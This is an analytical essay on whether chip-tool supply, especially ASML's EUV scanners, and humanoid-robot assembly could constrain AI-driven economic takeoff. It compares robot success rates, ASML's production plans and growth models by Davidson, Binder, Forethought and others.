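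DeepMind called the test a proof of concept and did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long they took or how fast the production line ran, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese-language report. The number of attempts greatly affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. One failure in 25 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%, while 40 failures in 1,000 would narrow the range to roughly 95 to 97%.

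Results on other tasks vary widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives these success rates for the new model and the earlier model DeepMind compared it with.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a mug off a hook and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

A robot that drops half of what it sweeps up is still far from being able to route hoses inside a scanner. But the success rate on the toolbox task rose from 0% to 93% in one step, which suggests that today's failures are a poor guide to what robots will be able to do in three years. Gasgoo reports that across more than 200 tasks, success rates improved by 30 to 100% and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster.

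The job at Mercedes most closely resembles kitting, in which a worker collects the parts for the next assembly step and lays them out in order. Scanner assembly needs a lot of kitting because each machine has around 100,000 parts. Kitting is probably the first job that general-purpose robots could do for a toolmaker, since putting a part in the wrong tray does no harm if someone notices the mistake.

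A 96% success rate would be far too low for fitting parts without a way to catch mistakes. A robot that fitted 100,000 parts at that rate would get 4,000 of them wrong. If it noticed every failure and could try each part up to three times, with the same chance of success each time, the number would fall to about six. Technicians make mistakes too (their error rate on vacuum bolts is 5%), and toolmakers already test for them. Noticing a mistake before it causes damage may therefore matter more than succeeding on the first try, since a loose bolt takes a few minutes to fix but a scratched mirror could cause a delay of months.

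A toolmaker might be able to align optics without humanoid robots by fitting motors to the adjustment screws and having software repeatedly measure and correct the alignment. The motors would have to hold their position as steadily as a locked screw or be removed after alignment.

### How much output robots could add

Faster assembly shortens only part of the cycle time. The example here uses a scanner that spends 15 weeks in its slot, the lower end of ASML's target, and assumes both the split between stages and the savings.

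| Stage | Without robots | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting parts, cables and hoses | 5 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| Alignment and testing | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Waiting for parts or people | 2 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| **Total** | **15 weeks** | **12 weeks** |

The same slots could then produce 25% more scanners. If the mechanic in Veldhoven was describing the assembly of a whole scanner, and not just one section, output would rise by less than 10% even if the robots worked instantly, because they would save only a little over one week out of 15.

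ASML also has less to gain from night work than a company that closes in the evening, because its cleanroom already runs around the clock. It has enough floor space for its planned growth through 2028, so freeing slots alone would not produce more scanners before then.

The saving in labour is more valuable. If robots did a third of the assembly work, each technician could complete 50% more machines. At 30% annual growth, ASML needs 44% more assembly labour after two years, so its existing technicians could handle that growth without any recruits, provided the robots took over the right tasks. Robots that only fetch parts would not relieve a shortage of people who can align optics, although they would give those people more time for it.

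Robots are also faster to train in large numbers. Once one robot can fit a difficult hose, a toolmaker can copy its software to every identical robot in a day, whereas each technician has to be taught. A new assembly hall could then open with robots already able to do the routine work. The toolmaker would also keep these skills through a slump, since it can store robots more easily than it can keep idle technicians.

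Parts suppliers could gain more from robots than ASML could. A workshop with staff for two shifts on weekdays might run its milling machines for 80 hours a week. If robots loaded the machines, cleaned the parts and carried them to inspection outside those shifts, the machines might run for 150 hours. Output would then rise by 88% without any new milling machines, as long as the workshop could get enough metal and cutting tools. The robots could be slow, because a milling machine may take hours to finish a part.

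The gain disappears if the machines already run all the time. An optics plant that already polishes day and night would get very little from robots that loaded its machines, and it could still limit the number of scanners. Suppose instead that robots let ASML's slowest supplier raise its output by an extra 30% in total over two years, while the other suppliers keep up. ASML's growth would rise from 30% to about 48% a year and then fall back, because the supplier cannot run its machines for more than 168 hours a week.

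### Whether there would be enough robots

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output had been doubling every six months. They think the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, currently limits production to about 500,000 a year. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year, and a typical humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal. Building 500,000 robots would therefore use the entire supply of both types, leaving none for other industries.

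Toolmakers would need only a small fraction of the robots that could be produced in a year. If ASML's 2,500 cleanroom workers each work 40 hours a week, about 600 are present at any time, on average. Replacing a third of their work would take 200 robots that are as fast as people, or 440 that are half as fast and spend a tenth of their time charging or under repair. ASML accounts for about a quarter of the world's wafer fab equipment sales. If other toolmakers need robots in the same proportion to their sales, the industry needs just under 2,000. Even if suppliers need five times as many as the toolmakers, the total is about 11,000, or 2% of a year's production at the present ceiling.

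This estimate assumes a fairly basic humanoid, and tool assembly may need more complicated hands. Denain and Rivière note that Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and that such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. That would lower the ceiling to about 170,000 robots a year, still many times what toolmakers need. Toolmakers could also use fixed robot arms for jobs such as loading milling machines. Factories bought about 570,000 of these arms in 2025.

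Politics and security concerns could limit which robots toolmakers use. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, and many robot bodies come from China. ASML's guards made Omroep Brabant's reporter take off his watch and empty his pockets before entering, so the company is unlikely to welcome a robot that sends video of its cleanroom to an outside supplier. Western-made robots running software on ASML's own computers would avoid most of these problems but would probably cost more.

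A capable robot would still have to qualify for each job. It would have to make about 3,000 vacuum joints without a failure to show with reasonable confidence that it spoils fewer than one in 1,000. At one joint every ten minutes on a test rig, that would take three weeks. Contamination is harder to rule out, because a trace of grease from the robot's wrist might dim a mirror only after months of use. A toolmaker in a hurry would probably start its robots on frames, cables and outer covers, and keep them away from the optics until the first machines they helped build had been running for a while.

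## What takeoff models assume about tool supply

Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of a takeoff, in which AI systems and robots help produce more AI systems and robots. The main models include chips or machinery in some form, but do not treat toolmaking as an industry with its own delays. Their growth rates range from about 25% a year to well over 100%.

### How a delay slows growth

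Take an economy whose factories, machines and robots can produce new capital worth *a* times their own value each year. If new capital takes *L* years to start working, the capital that starts work today comes from the smaller economy of *L* years ago. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *a* · e^(−*gL*)

Here *g* is a continuous rate, which multiplies output by e^*g* each year. The table uses *a* = 1.

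| Delay | *g* | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 172% | 0.7 years |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 102% | 1.0 years |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 43 months | 0.32 | 38% | 2.2 years |

The last two delays are roughly those of the urgent and ordinary tool factories estimated earlier.

Delay also reduces the benefit of more productive machines. Doubling *a* doubles the growth rate if there is no delay, but with a two-year delay it raises *g* only from 0.43 to 0.60. Cutting the delay to one year would raise *g* by about as much.

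The equation suits a whole economy better than a single toolmaker, since ASML does not use scanners to build scanners. But it shows why a model's result can depend heavily on whether a machine takes one month or two years to arrive.

### Davidson's estimate for chips

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives a median estimate of about three years for AI to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. The model tracks "effective compute", the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

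In the model, governments and companies at some point "wake up" to AI's value and start making chips as fast as they can. From then on, chip production grows at a continuous rate of 22%, or about 25% a year. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* bases that rate on four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Continuous growth rate |
|---|---|
| Revenue of the whole chip industry | 6–18% |
| Revenue of TSMC | 14–29% |
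| Wartime munitions output | 20–45% |
| Time to build a fab, used as a doubling time | 14–35% |

Davidson gave the first row little weight, drew a rough range from each of the others and averaged the midpoints. He would have been surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%. He calls the report's growth figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

None of this evidence covers toolmaking. The last row comes closest, by assuming that the world can double its fabs in the time it takes to build one, which is possible only if toolmakers can supply the machines for all the new fabs. Davidson thought this rate of doubling was an aggressive assumption. The model also includes a delay between hardware research and the production of new chips, because some designs need new fabs. That delay would be longer if toolmakers first had to build factories of their own.

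Chip production in the model speeds up further as AI enlarges the economy. If growth in world output rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster. In the median simulation, world output is doubling every 0.7 years a year before full automation. The model has no separate limit for the machines that would make the extra chips.

Davidson's 25% growth rate is close to what the industry expects without a takeoff. By the earlier figures, the stock of EUV scanners grows 21 to 22% a year in 2027 and 2028. But Davidson meant the rate for a world expanding as fast as it could, so it now looks somewhat low.

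Updating Davidson's estimate with recent chip revenue would give a rate that is far too high. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* attributes the market's growth mainly to price rises and puts growth in chip sales at only 11% in constant dollars.

### Models of an industrial explosion

If robots could build more robots and the factories to make them, the whole economy might grow much faster, which researchers call an industrial explosion. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 paper by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if machines did all the work and all output were reinvested. It uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment and buildings each industry uses.

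With free labour and present working hours, the economy would double in 1.1 years. Binder then added the cost of robots and computing, more expensive mining and energy, and delays in delivering new capital. With these additions, the economy would double in 1.2 years if factories ran as hard as in wartime, and in about nine months if they never stopped. The calculation includes no new technology beyond what is needed to replace human workers.

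Binder's main case assumes that equipment takes one month to start working and buildings take six. It therefore applies the same delay to an excavator and an EUV scanner, although the scanner's lead time is more than a year. The tables cover 2017, before chipmakers began production with EUV. The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy, although the country imports its EUV scanners from the Netherlands.

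Longer equipment delays change Binder's answer less than one might expect. With buildings at six months, raising the delay for all equipment from about five weeks to six months lowers *g* only from 0.66 to 0.58. A small industry can also make up for a long delay by starting more work in advance. If scanners take two years to arrive and start working in an economy growing at Binder's wartime rate, fabs have to order

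e^(0.59 × 2) ≈ 3.3

times as many as they need today. If toolmakers have to build a factory first and the whole process takes four years, the figure is about 11. Such an economy could afford this, because chip tools make up a small part of its capital. At the start of a takeoff, however, nobody will have placed those orders four years earlier.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects total output to take several years to double for the first time, because today's economy has few robots and the machine tools to build them are scarce. In the paper's simulation, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. The simulation groups the economy into 71 sectors, which is too coarse to show chip tools separately.

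Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) uses two simpler methods to estimate that the number of robots could first double in about a year. The first divides the value of American manufacturers' physical capital by the value they add each year. The result is about two, which suggests a doubling time of two years, though better management by AI could shorten it. The second starts with a hypothetical $100,000 robot that does work worth $240,000 a year. The robot would repay its cost in five months, but having to build new factories would lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour could then shorten it to about one year.

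Forethought thinks AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, before robots take over the work. This estimate combines workers who are twice as productive, firms that are three times as well run, and twice as many manual workers. A tenfold increase would take ASML from 65 low-NA scanners a year to 650. Better direction might raise output a lot in module assembly but much less in mirror polishing.

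Forethought has no separate estimate for chip tools, but it warns that one kind of capital could hold back growth if it gets cheaper more slowly than the rest and nothing can replace it.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model available on Epoch AI's website, converts investment into effective compute, then uses that compute to automate work. The first step allows for "frictions and limits" on how fast AI can scale. Slow toolmaking would be one such friction, but the model has no module for the chip supply chain. Its three modules cover AI development, automation and the wider economy.

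### Comparison with toolmakers' plans

| Estimate | What grows | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Chips made each year | 25% | 3.2 years |
| Forethought | Robots | about 100% | about 1 year |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | All physical output | 80–159% | 9–14 months |
| SEMI's forecast for 2026–28 | Sales of chip equipment | 18% | 4.2 years |
| ASML's plans for 2027–28 | Low-NA EUV scanners | 30% | 2.6 years |

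To keep pace with the slower of Binder's two rates, ASML would have to increase its output from 65 low-NA scanners a year to about 380 in the third year. It would build 143 that year if output grew 30% a year, and only about 270 even at 60% a year, the optimistic estimate for AI engineering in an earlier section.

ASML made its plans with human technicians and some fear of a slump, while the robot models assume away both, so the gap between the rows does not show that Binder or Forethought is wrong. But a model that applies the robot models' growth rates to advanced chips needs to explain how scanner output could grow almost three times as fast as ASML planned.

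### Sceptical estimates

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. They multiplied the probabilities of the steps they thought it required. One step was a huge expansion of chip production and power supply, which they gave about even odds, so making it certain would only have roughly doubled their estimate. The step they considered least likely, at 16%, was the cost of running human-level AI falling below $25 an hour.

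Equipment sales have grown by about 16% a year since then, counting SEMI's forecast for 2026. If that continued until 2043, they would reach 19 times their 2023 level. That is a large expansion even without a takeoff, although some of it would be inflation.

According to a study of data centres, also from 2023, growth above 40% a year is probably unrealistic. Growth in chip equipment as a whole has stayed well below that rate and is expected to be 23% in 2026. ASML's low-NA output should rise by 48%, but part of that increase would come from capacity it already had. Growth during the boom so far does not refute the 40% ceiling, but it doesn't show whether the ceiling would hold under takeoff demand.

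More recent assessments are less pessimistic about the next few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, forecasts that chip supply will not stop AI developers from scaling at the present pace before 2030. There could still be a severe shortage in a takeoff, when developers would want to grow much faster. The Samsung engineer estimated that advanced chip capacity would grow by 17 to 18% a year in that case, which is lower than Davidson's estimate.

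### Whether one slow input can hold back the rest

Binder argues that economies grow slowly today mainly because nobody can manufacture workers. Building many more factories would be pointless if no one could staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. The history of toolmaking partly supports this. Shortages of trained technicians and fear of the next slump have both limited expansion. Robots could relieve much of the shortage, and takeoff demand could remove much of the fear.

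Critics reply that output can depend on the slowest input. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that doubling advanced chip production every year might be the main obstacle. Binder was sceptical because chips are a small share of the capital required, but had not investigated it in detail. The reader answered that the real issue was whether money could make up for long lead times in such a complex industry, and that the bottleneck might appear only at the fourth doubling.

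For ASML, the first doubling would mean 130 low-NA scanners a year, not far above the 110 it has in mind for 2028. ASML could probably manage this by using its existing space better, though not within a year. The fourth doubling would mean 1,040 scanners a year, which would fill 300 assembly slots even at a cycle time of 15 weeks. That would require many new buildings and a much larger Zeiss.

*The limits to explosive growth*, a critique from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, traces predictions of explosive growth to a type of economic model in which output rises in proportion to capital. In these models, doubling the capital stock doubles output, no matter how many times it has doubled before. If the model includes a kind of capital that cannot double, output falls short of doubling by an amount that depends on how easily producers can substitute something else.

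One common formula makes this easier to see. Let *x* be the supply of advanced chips and *z* the supply of everything else, both starting at 1, and let *s* be the importance of chips:

output = (*s* · *x*^(−0.5) + (1 − *s*) · *z*^(−0.5))^(−2)

The exponent corresponds to Davidson's best guess for how strongly tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. If chip supply stays fixed while everything else grows tenfold, output rises almost sevenfold when *s* is 10% and 9.6-fold when *s* is 1%. If producers can't substitute at all, output doesn't rise.

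A shortage of scanners could therefore have little effect on the production of houses or solar panels while severely limiting growth in computing power. The effect on robots depends on how much computing each one needs. Binder assumes that a server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers, so replacing a billion workers would take around 60 million chips. If replacing each worker took 100 times as much computing, which is within the range of uncertainty Binder cites, the total would be about six billion chips.

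Binder wrote in an August article that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. The May figures suggest a larger effect: if robot bodies are ten times as expensive and workers need ten times as much computing, the doubling time rises from 0.88 to 1.5 years at wartime working hours. Even this increase understates the effect of a physical shortage, because paying ten times as much for a scanner does not necessarily speed up its delivery.

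Another reader pointed out that production of older chips might be much easier to scale up than production of chips made with EUV. Robots that can run on older chips would reduce the need for EUV scanners, but the additional fabs making those chips would still need immersion scanners, etchers and deposition tools.

Binder argues that people freed from other jobs could do the tasks that robots can't. If one task in 20 still needs humans, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This works for tasks that people can learn quickly. But a laid-off accountant could not soon learn to align EUV mirrors, so a shortage of skilled workers could hold back toolmaking well before production had grown 20-fold.

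*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists production bottlenecks among nine arguments against explosive growth. The available models can show that fast growth is physically possible for an economy already built for it. They are much weaker evidence about the first few years, when ASML and Zeiss would have to start from their present factories. A forum post sharing Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, similarly argued that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

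### A takeoff on existing chips

Better algorithms could drive a takeoff with little new hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, distinguishes AI that improves its own software, AI that designs better chips and AI that builds more chips. Software improvements don't require new chipmaking tools. Building more chips does, and better chip designs sometimes do too, because the most advanced ones can depend on new scanners and fabs.

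Davidson's 2023 figures show how much this matters. Before AI speeds up research, the sources of growth in effective compute after the "wake up" are roughly these:

| Source | Continuous growth rate |
|---|---|
| More chips | 22% |
| More computing per dollar | 23% |
| Better software | 31% |
| **Total** | **76%** |

At 76%, effective compute doubles every 11 months. If toolmakers could not expand and chip production stayed level, it would still double every 15 months. Developers can also devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run. Davidson estimated that by about 2030 this could still increase the largest run 10- to 100-fold without any new chips.

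Progress could be much faster once AI does the software research itself. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. On a fixed stock of chips, twice as efficient software also means twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Davidson's central value for *r* is 1.25, so each doubling takes 13% less time. If the first takes a month, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take about six months. With *r* = 0.8, the low end of Davidson's range, each doubling takes 19% longer and ten of them take about two years.

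A real feedback loop would eventually slow down, because easy improvements run out. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that in March 2025 Davidson thought the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, and that ten years' worth was possible. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also focused on software in its December 2025 model and took growth in computing power as given.

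Chips could still limit this kind of takeoff, because AI researchers need them for experiments as well as for thinking. If testing each new algorithm takes a large training run, a thousand times as many AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for chips.

More efficient software would probably increase demand for tools, since each chip could do more valuable work. Toolmakers could then face takeoff demand before they had begun to expand. A scanner ordered on the first day would produce its first chips 18 to 24 months later, and much of the software progress might have happened by then.
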